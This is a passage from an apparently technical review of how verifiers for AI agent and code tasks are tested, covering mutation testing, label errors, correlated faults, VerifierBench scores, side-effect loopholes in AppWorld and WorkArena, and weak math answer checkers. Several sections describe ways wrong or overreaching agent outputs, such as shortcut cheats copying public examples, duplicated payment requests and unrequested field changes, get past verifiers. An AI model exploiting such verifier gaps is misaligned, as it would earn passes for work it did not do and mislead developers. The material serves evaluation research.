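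Targeted repairs cause the same problem even though they improve the verifier. For example, the faulty sorting verifier might fail its test because it accepts [1,2,2] and the empty list for the input [3,1,2]. A model could repair it by adding a check that the output has as many numbers as the input and the same total. The repaired verifier gives the right verdict on every candidate tried so far and accepts only one of the 26 wrong lists, [2,2,2], down from nine. The known-bad inputs no longer help to find this remaining error, because the model wrote the repair to fit them.

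Developers can get fresh evidence by testing the repaired verifier on inputs that played no part in the repair. If one of those inputs exposes a fault and they repair the verifier again, they need another fresh set for the next test. They can still use the old inputs to check that later changes do not bring back a fault.

### A perfect score followed by an audit

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, tested a verifier on a list they had used to tune it and then on new inputs. Their 3,000 tasks come from 500 existing programs, such as physical simulations and molecular biology tools. An agent sees some of a program's inputs and outputs and writes a new program that should behave the same way. The verifier runs the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares the outputs with the original program's. A fixed procedure generates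 the tasks without a language model, so the study is evidence about testing verifiers but not about how well models write them.

Li and colleagues found that the verifier easily rejected conspicuous errors, so they built a harder stress suite of 28,808 invalid and 7,065 valid outputs. Of the invalid outputs, 9,901 were what a program would produce if it ignored one of its inputs. Based on the results, they changed the numerical tolerances for audio and geographical data and made the comparison of three-dimensional shapes stricter. The verifier then made no errors on the suite.

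Li and colleagues had used the same suite to adjust the verifier, so the 28,808 rejections were not an independent sample. If they had been, the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate would be about 0.01%. Also, 9,260 of the invalid outputs contained a number pushed just or well beyond the verifier's own tolerance. Rejecting them shows that the code applies its tolerance correctly, but not that the tolerance is right for the task.

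Li and colleagues then froze the verifier and audited it with 1,200 new cases. They had tried the program that generates these cases on 100 tasks, which they left out of the audit. The audit used 100 other tasks: two from each of 46 software families and eight that they had marked in advance as high-risk. The new errors included wrong units, fields that contradicted each other and outputs spliced together from two scenarios. The verifier's verdict differed from the label in nine of the 1,200 cases.

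| Type of output | Valid cases rejected | Invalid cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0 of 376 | 2 of 752 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 6 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

The verifier accepted three of the 800 invalid cases, or 0.38%. That rate is low, but it is about 36 times the limit that the stress suite would have implied. Overall agreement was 99.25%, but the verifier rejected a quarter of the valid shapes. All six rejected shapes represented the correct surface with a different arrangement of small flat pieces. The verifier had accepted the harmless changes to shapes in the stress suite, such as moving the whole object or listing its pieces in a different order.

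The audit was a better test than the stress suite because it came after the freeze. However, the stress suite had covered the whole collection, so the developers had already tuned the verifier on the software in the audit. Only the alterations were new, and the same team designed them.

Li and colleagues report another perfect score that follows from how they selected their tasks. They wrote three simple cheats, each of which returns an output copied from the public examples, and admitted a task to the collection only if all three failed on it. The cheats therefore solved none of the 3,000 tasks. Li and colleagues point out that this result is not evidence of resistance to other shortcuts.

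### Do mutants stand in for real mistakes?

Many known-bad inputs are mutants, so their value depends on whether small deliberate edits are a good substitute for real mistakes. Mutation testing assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a typical fault is a small departure from a correct program. It also assumes that tests which catch small faults catch larger ones, which is known as the coupling effect.

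Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined the coupling effect with 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared two test suites that differed by a single new or strengthened test, which caught the fault that the other suite missed. They then ran both suites on mutants of the repaired program. If the suite with that test killed more mutants, a developer could have noticed the gap in the weaker suite from the mutants it failed to kill.

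The better suite killed more mutants for 73% of the faults. For the other 95 faults, the number killed did not change. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could help with 32 of these, for instance by swapping two arguments of the same type. They found no suitable kind of edit for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the developers had used the wrong algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it. Others involved numerical overflow, or code they should have left out.

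A test suite is a verifier for programs, so this result applies directly to verifiers of code. For about a quarter of the real faults, testing with mutants did not reveal that the verifier would accept the faulty program. Even when it did, the evidence could be slight, because a new test that ran no additional lines of code killed only two more mutants on average, out of the many generated.

Mutants were more useful for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues generated thousands of suites automatically and counted only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison had run. For 182 of the 194 faults they could study this way, suites that caught the real fault killed significantly more mutants than suites that missed it. But the researchers did not hold the number of tests constant, and larger suites may catch more faults of every kind.

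Earlier evidence was more limited. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. As Just and colleagues note, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults. A later study of that program, using a different mutation tool, found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and detecting the program's real faults.

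These studies concern mistakes made by human programmers, and the assumption that programs are nearly right may not hold for programs written by models. In the tasks built by Li and colleagues, the language model Qwen3.8-Max produced 2,781 programs that would run, of which 1,591 gave the same output for different hidden inputs. Single edits to a correct program would rarely produce one that ignores its inputs. A tester who wants known-bad inputs that resemble a model's mistakes therefore also needs to collect some of those mistakes.

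### Where the labels come from

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. The "known-bad" label comes from an oracle, which may be a person, another program, or the assumption that a particular edit breaks a correct solution. Any of these can be wrong, so accepting a known-bad input proves a verifier unsound only if the input really is bad.

Mutants that behave exactly like the original are one source of wrong labels. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a if a < b and b otherwise. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" makes no difference, because the two versions take different branches only when a and b are equal, and then both return the same value.

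Li and colleagues checked their labels by asking two annotators to judge 200 of the audit cases without seeing the expected answers. The annotators agreed on 192 cases and resolved their differences on the rest. Their final verdicts matched 196 of the original labels and 196 of the verifier's verdicts, so the labels were wrong as often as the verifier in this sample. The verifier's four errors were two false acceptances and two false rejections. The sample included only 100 invalid cases, so two false acceptances are compatible with a true rate as high as 6.2%.

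Even a 2% error rate in the labels matters when a verifier has to match every one. If each of 60 labels has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 70% chance that at least one is wrong, in which case a perfect verifier would fail the test. If the developers responded by changing the verifier, they would replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

Two of the invalid outputs that the verifier accepted in the audit came from circuit tasks and were off by a single unit, which was within the verifier's tolerance. Whether the label or the verifier is wrong depends on how much precision the task needs. Reading the written requirements may not resolve the dispute, because Staats and colleagues define correctness by an ideal specification that those requirements may fail to capture.

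## Why does an author's own testing miss the author's mistakes?

When one model writes both a verifier and the inputs that test it, both depend on how that model read the task. Let r̂(x) be the verdict its reading gives candidate x, and r*(x), as before, the verdict the designer intended. The model writes V to agree with r̂ and labels its test inputs by r̂. If V's verdicts match all the labels, V agrees with r̂ on those inputs. The test cannot reveal where r̂ differs from r*, because the model never had r* to compare with.

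This could happen in DeepSeek's travel task, where a hotel at exactly 800 yuan falls under both a strict limit on restaurant spending and a looser one. Suppose the designer wants the strict limit to apply, but the model applies the looser one. It might write a "known-good" itinerary with an 800-yuan hotel and meals that meet only the looser limit. The verifier accepts the itinerary, which matches the label, so the model counts the result as a success.

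*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes this problem for programs and their tests, and adds another that doesn't require a misreading. An author can understand a task correctly and still test only the behaviour it thought of. In the sorting example, an author who thinks of errors as numbers in the wrong order never tries [1,2,2]. The tests then lack the revealing input, whereas a misreading would have produced a wrong label.

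Both problems tend to put the gaps in an author's tests in the same places as the author's faults. Ghanem expresses this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Let b be the probability that the author makes a fault on a task and t the probability that the tests miss it. Both vary from task to task. Averaged over tasks, the probability that a fault gets through is

E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t).

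The covariance is positive if the tests are most likely to miss mistakes on the tasks where the author is most likely to make them. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Verifier is faulty | Tests miss the fault | Fault gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying the two averages, 20% and 30%, would predict that faults get through on 6% of tasks, but the true figure is 10%. If a developer planted faults evenly across the tasks, the tests would miss 30% of them. The tests miss half of the author's own faults, because most of those are in the hard tasks. Planted faults can therefore make an author's tests look better than they are. Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence by dividing the miss rate for the author's own faults by the miss rate for planted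 faults. Here the ratio is about 1.7, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

### How well models write verifiers

VerifierBench measures the faults that remain after a model has tested its own verifier. Yin and colleagues gave each model 90 minutes per task, along with the instruction and environment that a solver would receive. They withheld the reference verifier and all 4,993 test candidates until the model had submitted its verifier. The model's only evidence of how its verifier behaved came from running drafts on candidates it wrote itself.

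They ran 19 models in the same agent framework, Pi, and scored them by normalised balanced accuracy. This is the percentage of valid candidates accepted plus the percentage of invalid candidates rejected, minus 100, with every task weighted equally. A verifier that gives the same verdict to everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on the 222 tasks. The selection below includes the highest and lowest value in each column.

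| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The models' weakness on valid candidates came mainly from two kinds of task. Their verifiers accepted an average of 27.7% of valid candidates when judging the state an agent left behind, such as a changed customer account, and 40.2% when judging code repairs. For function calls, they accepted 79.2%, and eight of the 19 models did better on valid candidates than on invalid ones. The verifiers rejected an average of between 85% and 91% of invalid candidates on all three kinds of task.

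The agent framework also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best score of the 36 combinations of model and framework, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. The frameworks differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the scores don't show which of these caused the changes. Yin and colleagues generated only one set of verifiers for each combination, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

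Yin and colleagues analysed records for nine models. Verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. The same pattern appeared in a separate batch of verifiers that GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, wrote under four settings. In each setting, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. About a third of the model's verifiers would therefore get a perfect score on known-bad inputs while accepting no correct solution.

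### A banking task

One of these verifiers checks a customer-service task about a credit card. The agent has to submit the card application the customer requested and record a closure reason. It may also look up the customer's history of disputed payments, which is a read-only query on the public list of tools.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier meant to catch unrelated changes by comparing each action with an allowlist of the tools an agent may use. The model left the dispute-history query off the list. All nine valid candidates in the hidden set used that query, and the verifier rejected them all for making an unsupported change. It rejected them before replaying their actions, so it never checked whether they had completed the task.

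The model had written a correct example, but it did not use the query, so it could not reveal the gap in the allowlist. The verifier returned FAIL even on this example, because replaying its actions required another run of the environment and the model had used all 20 it was permitted. The model wrote that it had not finished testing correct solutions, but still submitted the verifier.

### Self-tests that miss the fault

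Yin and colleagues examined 16 GPT-6 Astra verifiers, from 12 tasks, that imposed a condition the task did not require. These verifiers made 119 false rejections in total. For eight of them, including the one for the banking task, no correct solution had ever passed a complete self-test. These eight rejected all 72 valid candidates they judged. One was meant to recognise an order containing three office items, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only the keyboard and the chair and rejected every valid solution.

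The model had 20 runs for both exploring the environment and testing its verifier. When Yin and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort in Pi, it used up its runs on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it used them up before writing a first version of the verifier. The overall score hardly changed, from 59.0 to 59.5.

The other eight verifiers had passed their self-tests, but those tests used only solutions that the unnecessary condition already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. One task was to repair a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although Django keeps ordinary program code in files with that name. All four valid patches in the hidden set changed one of these files, while the model's own correct patch changed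 a different file, `query.py`. The model fixed several technical problems until its correct patch passed and its wrong ones failed, but it never tested the restriction.

The same model wrote a verifier for this task in Claude Code without the restriction. It accepted all four valid patches, and both verifiers rejected all ten invalid ones, so the restriction caught no additional invalid patches. In Claude Code, too, the model had tested only correct patches that changed `query.py`, so broader testing does not explain why this verifier was better.

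In another comparison, the verifier that passed its self-tests was worse than one whose self-test never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both for a task about cancelling bookings, in which each verifier receives the agent's function calls as structured data and as raw text. The Codex version required the raw text to be in JSON, a common data format, although the task did not. Its self-test with a correct example supplied only the structured data, so the JSON check did not run. The verifier then rejected all seven valid hidden candidates. In Pi, a technical problem stopped the model from running its self-test, but the verifier it wrote there accepted all seven. Both verifiers rejected all 20 invalid candidates.

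More known-bad inputs would not have exposed any of these conditions. Suppose a verifier passes a candidate only if it satisfies both A, the checks the task requires, and B, an unnecessary check. Adding B can change a PASS to a FAIL, but never the reverse. Since every known-bad input should FAIL, B cannot cause an error on one. B may even reject a wrong candidate that A would pass, which would hide a gap in A. A developer who keeps whichever draft rejects the most known-bad inputs will therefore tend to favour drafts with unnecessary conditions.

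More correct solutions of the same kind would not help either, because none of fifty different repairs to `query.py` would trigger the restriction on `__init__.py`. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a verifier back to the task's instruction, tool definitions or rules. The tester then writes a valid candidate that varies something the rules leave open, such as which file a patch changes, and an invalid one that breaks a single requirement. They did not test whether models that follow this advice write better verifiers.

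Yin and colleagues also chose the 16 verifiers to explain failures they had already seen, so the cases show how self-tests go wrong but not how often. All 16 verifiers came from one model. Yin and colleagues identified the conditions by reading the code, without removing each condition and rerunning the verifier.

### Does a separate tester help?

A tester that has not seen the author's reasoning may notice what the author overlooked. Sion and April used test suites to compare such a tester with the author on three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each service had a written specification of ten requirements, and the three had 46 planted faults in total. Each fault was a small edit that made a correct program fail a hidden test suite while still passing a few public tests.

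Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and tests for it. The same model then acted as a tester in a fresh context, with no access to the author's conversation or tests. It wrote tests from the specification, then read the program and added more, some of them aimed at mutants that its earlier tests had missed. GPT-5.5, from another provider, did the same job separately. Sion and April ran each service five times and preregistered their two main comparisons. The table gives the average share of planted faults that each set of tests caught.

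| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's author | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider's model, fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same model in a fresh context caught 11 faults more often than the author did and one less often, with no difference on the other 34. If each of those 12 faults had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). However, the fresh tester also used about 126,000 extra tokens per run and received feedback from mutants. Another fresh tester, which saw only the specification, used about 67,000 tokens and caught 90.6% of the faults, achieving about half of the first tester's improvement over the author.

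The author's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the study found oversights but no shared misreading. On the payments service, for example, the author correctly tied each idempotency key to a user. An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated payment request and avoid charging twice. But the author never tested this tie, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to a login session instead. Because no shared misreading occurred, the study does not show how often a fresh context would correct one. A fresh context may at least raise doubtful points. In all five runs, the two-stage fresh tester asked whether an empty idempotency key was valid, which the researchers had deliberately left open and the author never raised.

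GPT-5.5 did not improve detection. It caught 13 of the faults less often than the same-model tester did, and it caught none more often. It also used little more than half as many tokens, and Sion and April compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 could just as well have done worse because it is a weaker tester as because it comes from a different provider, so the result is not evidence that testers from other providers are generally worse.

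Separate testers also make mistakes. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests were wrong and failed on the correct reference program. Most of these required behaviour that the specification left open. The first measurement was 7% to 11% because the researchers' software ran every test without arguments, so tests that needed them crashed on every program. In one run, the authoring model pointed out this error and refused to change its correct program.

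Even a low rate of wrong tests matters if a program has to pass them all. After the researchers corrected their software, the two-stage fresh tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Separate authors can also make the same mistake without communicating. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

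Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used combinations of five agent frameworks, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed a screening test of 200 random inputs. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no errors. But two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

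The most common fault was geometric. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

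Changing the programming language did not remove the shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The experiment covers only one specification, with one attempt per combination, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

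Combining programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took the majority verdict of every possible group of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. A majority vote removes a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not one that two share. The same limit applies when a developer labels a test input with the majority answer from several models.

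Ghanem cites two further studies with similar findings. Nogueira and colleagues studied programs from twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote among five gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A tester with a different name or supplier may therefore still miss the same faults as the author, so a developer has to measure whether it does.

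### Can models find the failing input?

A separate tester must also be able to find an input that exposes a fault, and early results were poor. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, February 2025) introduced REFUTE, a collection of 324 incorrect programs from programming contests. A model receives a problem and a faulty program, and writes a script that prints an input. The attempt succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's. Sinha and colleagues removed any program that random inputs could break within a minute, so a model had to reason about the fault.

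The best agents made fewer than 9% of the programs fail. One of them used OpenAI's o3-mini, which, judging by its contest rating, could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Showing o3-mini a correct solution barely raised its success rate without tools, to 9.3%. For the models of that time, being able to solve a problem did not mean being able to find the error in someone else's solution.

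Newer models do far better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,046 incorrect programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests until other users found inputs that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% with one attempt per program and no tools, and the highest score in the comparison was 77%. These are not the REFUTE programs, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but the difference is large. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that similarly looks for inputs that break programs, in this case ones that pass a benchmark's own tests but fail the contest's official ones.

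Training can make a model better at finding inputs that break incorrect programs if the reward depends on finding them. Deng and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on a set of programs, 85% of which were wrong. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model nearly stopped running tests, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then gave most of the reward for an input that broke the program, and the share of incorrect programs the model could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

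Failing to find a counterexample is only partial evidence that a program is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on the tester's skill. If 30% of verifiers are faulty and a tester finds a confirmed counterexample for 9% of the faulty ones, 28% of the remaining verifiers are faulty. If the tester finds one for 67% of the faulty ones, the figure falls to 12%, though success rates on contest programs may not carry over to verifiers.

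The calculation also assumes that someone can confirm each counterexample. Sinha et al. and Deng et al. could do so by running a correct program on the same input. A developer with a new verifier may have no such program, so someone has to decide whether the disputed candidate is correct. If the model that wrote the verifier decides, it will apply the same reading of the task it used when writing it.

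## Which faults survive known-bad tests, and what catches more of them?

People and models that write known-bad inputs tend to think of obvious failures, such as an agent that does nothing, stops early or enters the wrong value. A verifier can reject all of these and still accept an agent that does the task but also changes something else, a program that fails only on rare inputs, or a wrong number that falls within a badly chosen tolerance. Audits from 2025 and 2026 measured such faults, and several also tried a remedy. Most remedies make the verifier stricter, so it may also start to reject correct candidates.

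### Changes nobody asked for

An agent should produce the result the task asks for, which software engineers call the postcondition, and change nothing else, which they call the frame condition. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the verifiers in two agent benchmarks check both. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and order items in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich took correct runs, made one edit to each and gave the result to the benchmark's verifier. When an edit added something, a separate check of the stored data showed whether the addition had taken effect.

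The verifiers rejected nearly all runs with missing or wrong work. AppWorld's rejected all 168. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93 and correctly accepted the other nine, because the form's default value was already the one the task requested. Abrich also gave verifiers 118 correct runs for nearly identical tasks, such as ones with a different amount or recipient, and the verifiers rejected them all.

Unrequested changes were harder to catch. In AppWorld, the edit repeated the last action that writes data. The repeat added no further writes in 33 of the 48 tasks, so accepting those runs may have been right. In the other 15, where it did, the verifiers rejected nine runs and accepted six. The six accepted runs came from two task templates with three variants each. In one template, the agent asks coworkers for their share of a dinner bill, and the repeated action sent one of them a second payment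 request. In the other, the repeated action added the same song to a queue twice.

Much like the sorting verifier, AppWorld's tests check which items occur but not how often. The tests for the dinner task group new requests by recipient, so a duplicate shares the original's entry and goes unnoticed. The tests for the music task compare sets of songs, which hold each song only once. Abrich added one count assertion to a copy of each template's tests. The repaired dinner tests require exactly one new request per coworker who owes money, and the repaired music tests require the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

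The repair caused no measured increase in false rejections, although the evidence is limited. Abrich also had 17 recorded runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on these tasks. The original tests had accepted 13, and the repaired tests accepted the same 13. But 12 of those runs had made the same change as the reference solution, so they were unlikely to reveal whether the new assertion rejects correct but unusual solutions. The thirteenth had also started playing music without being asked. Both versions of the tests accepted it because counting the songs in a queue doesn't show whether one is playing.

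WorkArena already had a guard against unrequested changes, a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich ran the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled an extra field. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons, so the result covers only 12 fields on two kinds of form.

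Running the verifier after every field partly solved the problem. It caught all 12 extra fields when the run filled them first. When the run filled them last, it caught the four drop-down menus but missed the eight fields that hold text or a link to another record. Abrich's explanation is that the browser reports a change to a text field only when the user leaves it. If that field is the last one, the browser reports the change when the user clicks to submit the form, just before the flag disappears. A tester who happened to fill the extra field first would have wrongly concluded that the guard worked. Abrich's repaired copy, which stores the flag outside the page, rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 without one.

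Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between omissions and additions partly reflects where Abrich looked. The six duplicates also amount to two faults, since variants of a template almost always receive the same verdict. A 2026 study by Sun, which Abrich cites, provides some outside support for the contrast. Sun altered the final states of tasks in three benchmarks, and the official verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. All ten they missed were side effects. Agents also repeat payment requests on their own. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, so none received an undeserved pass.

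An earlier version of the audit wrongly counted nine more false acceptances, on a hardware form. The program that filled in the form shared a settings object with the verifier and overwrote the serial number the verifier was meant to check for, so the verifier tested a different requirement from the one in the task. Abrich found the mistake by reading the code, after the audit's checks had missed it.

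A broader remedy would be to compare the whole final state with the expected one, instead of adding an assertion for each template. Abrich proposes this but did not test it. The comparison would reject correct runs when details such as timestamps can legitimately vary, or when a task has several valid outcomes. A badly designed version can reject every valid candidate, as the banking task's verifier did because of a harmless query.

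### Wrong programs that pass ordinary tests

Some wrong programs fail only on inputs with an unusual structure. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root within a time limit. A tree is a set of points that branch out from a root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, a path has roughly a dozen steps on average, so the program needs a little over a million steps. If the points form a single chain, which random tests almost never produce, it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

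Tests made by language models miss many faulty programs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written programs to the contest site LeetCode. The programs had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose test inputs come from language models. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

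Ma and colleagues also found that verifiers built mainly from model-generated data missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. The models' errors clustered, while human errors varied widely. The tests also had gaps in the LeetCode comparison, which used model-written programs. Such gaps therefore matter even when a verifier will only judge models' programs, though its developer may care less about human bugs.

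Adding more tests of the same kind has a limited effect. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a given wrong program, and ρ the average correlation between the tests' results. Then n tests are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, and the share of wrong programs caught levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). Suppose that p is 10% and ρ is 0.05. A hundred tests are then worth about 17 independent ones and catch 83% of wrong programs. A thousand catch 87%, and no number of them catches more than about 88%. If the tests were independent, a hundred would catch over 99.9%. The formula is an approximation, but Ma and colleagues saw the same levelling off when they tested programs on random inputs.

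Their remedy, SAGA, gives a language model ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with failed submissions, each paired with the same person's later correction. The model works out which pitfalls the correct solutions avoid and where the failed submissions went wrong, then writes programs that generate inputs to test for such errors. Running a correct solution on these inputs gives the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues compared SAGA with three other methods on 270 recent contest problems, each with about 41 wrong submissions. Every method produced 50 tests per problem.

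| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems where the tests caught every wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain: a model writes complete tests | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus: small changes to existing inputs | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct program | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA caught the most wrong programs, but on about two-thirds of the problems at least one known wrong program still passed SAGA's tests. A version that used only the correct solutions caught 88.0% of wrong programs, so most of the improvement over random inputs did not require failed submissions. Neither measure in the table counts correct programs that the tests wrongly reject, so a test suite that failed every program would score 100% on both.

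He and colleagues measured both kinds of error. In their method, GPT-4o first writes ten small inputs directly. It then writes generator programs, which can produce inputs too large for a model to write out reliably. If a problem's answer is yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each answer, because nearly all random inputs might give the same one. Finally, in a form of falsification testing, it describes several flawed solutions and the situations in which they would fail, then writes generators for those situations. Another program written by the model discards invalid inputs, and up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs.

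The table shows what each stage added. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels, for programs written by the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and for programs written by people. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct.

| Test inputs | Precision, model's programs | Correct ones rejected | Precision, human programs | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly by GPT-4o | 42.4% | 7.7% | 62.7% | 5.8% |
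| Plus generator programs | 64.7% | 8.0% | 76.8% | 6.8% |
| Plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 8.3% | 79.1% | 7.0% |

The inputs aimed at flawed solutions helped far more in catching the model's wrong programs than people's. A likely reason is slowness, since 30.0% of the wrong programs written by the three models in the study failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs.

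On average, the extra inputs raised false rejections by about one percentage point or less for the small model's programs and slightly more for people's. He and colleagues write that the increase always stayed within 1%, but their results include larger ones, such as a rise from 1.4% to 6.1% in the share of correct programs rejected for a 14-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems. Better tests can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. The tests in TACO, an older collection, rejected 21.0% of the small model's correct programs and also let through more wrong ones.

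Even with the full method, 44% of the small model's accepted programs for the hardest problems were wrong. The method also requires correct human solutions, which He and colleagues had for 68% of the problems they collected. About a quarter of the problems in the final set allow several correct outputs, so GPT-4o also had to write a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. That function is another machine-written verifier and can also have faults.

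Tests written by models are generally weak at catching programs that run too slowly. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compares 15 models, and all of them exposed a smaller share of the slow programs than of the programs that gave wrong answers. The highest-scoring model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers and 21.2% of the slow ones. Deng and colleagues found that newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, are much better at breaking wrong programs. But Abrich cites two audits from 2026 that still found large gaps in verifiers. The official verifier for KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, missed 16.9% of confirmed faults. The released verifiers for MathConstruct, which asks for mathematical objects, accepted all 127 invalid constructions that applied to them.

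### Answers the verifier misreads

A verifier can have the right criterion and still misread the candidate. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) finds such faults without human labels by rewriting correct mathematical answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break at the end. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is then a false rejection. Changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, produce known-bad inputs whose labels are just as certain.

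Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers. Two of the checkers are settings of the same library, math-verify. One looks for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other for plain expressions. The table covers correct answers rewritten in forms that each checker is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
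|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison after tidying | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Comparison as text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Most of the false rejections had trivial causes. In math-verify's LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Testing on known-bad inputs would not reveal any of these failures.

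The checker that compares answers in three stages never rejected a correct answer that it could read. But it crashed or timed out on all 634 answers written as sets or intervals and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. If a tester counts a crash as a FAIL, this checker would appear to catch every wrong answer written as a set or interval. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that receive any verdict, separately from accuracy.

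The same checker also accepted slightly wrong answers when the correct answer was large, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tester who used only the smaller answers would have seen 1,081 rejections in a row. The calculation used earlier for 60 rejections would then put the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate at about 0.3%, although the true rate for the larger answers was 100%.

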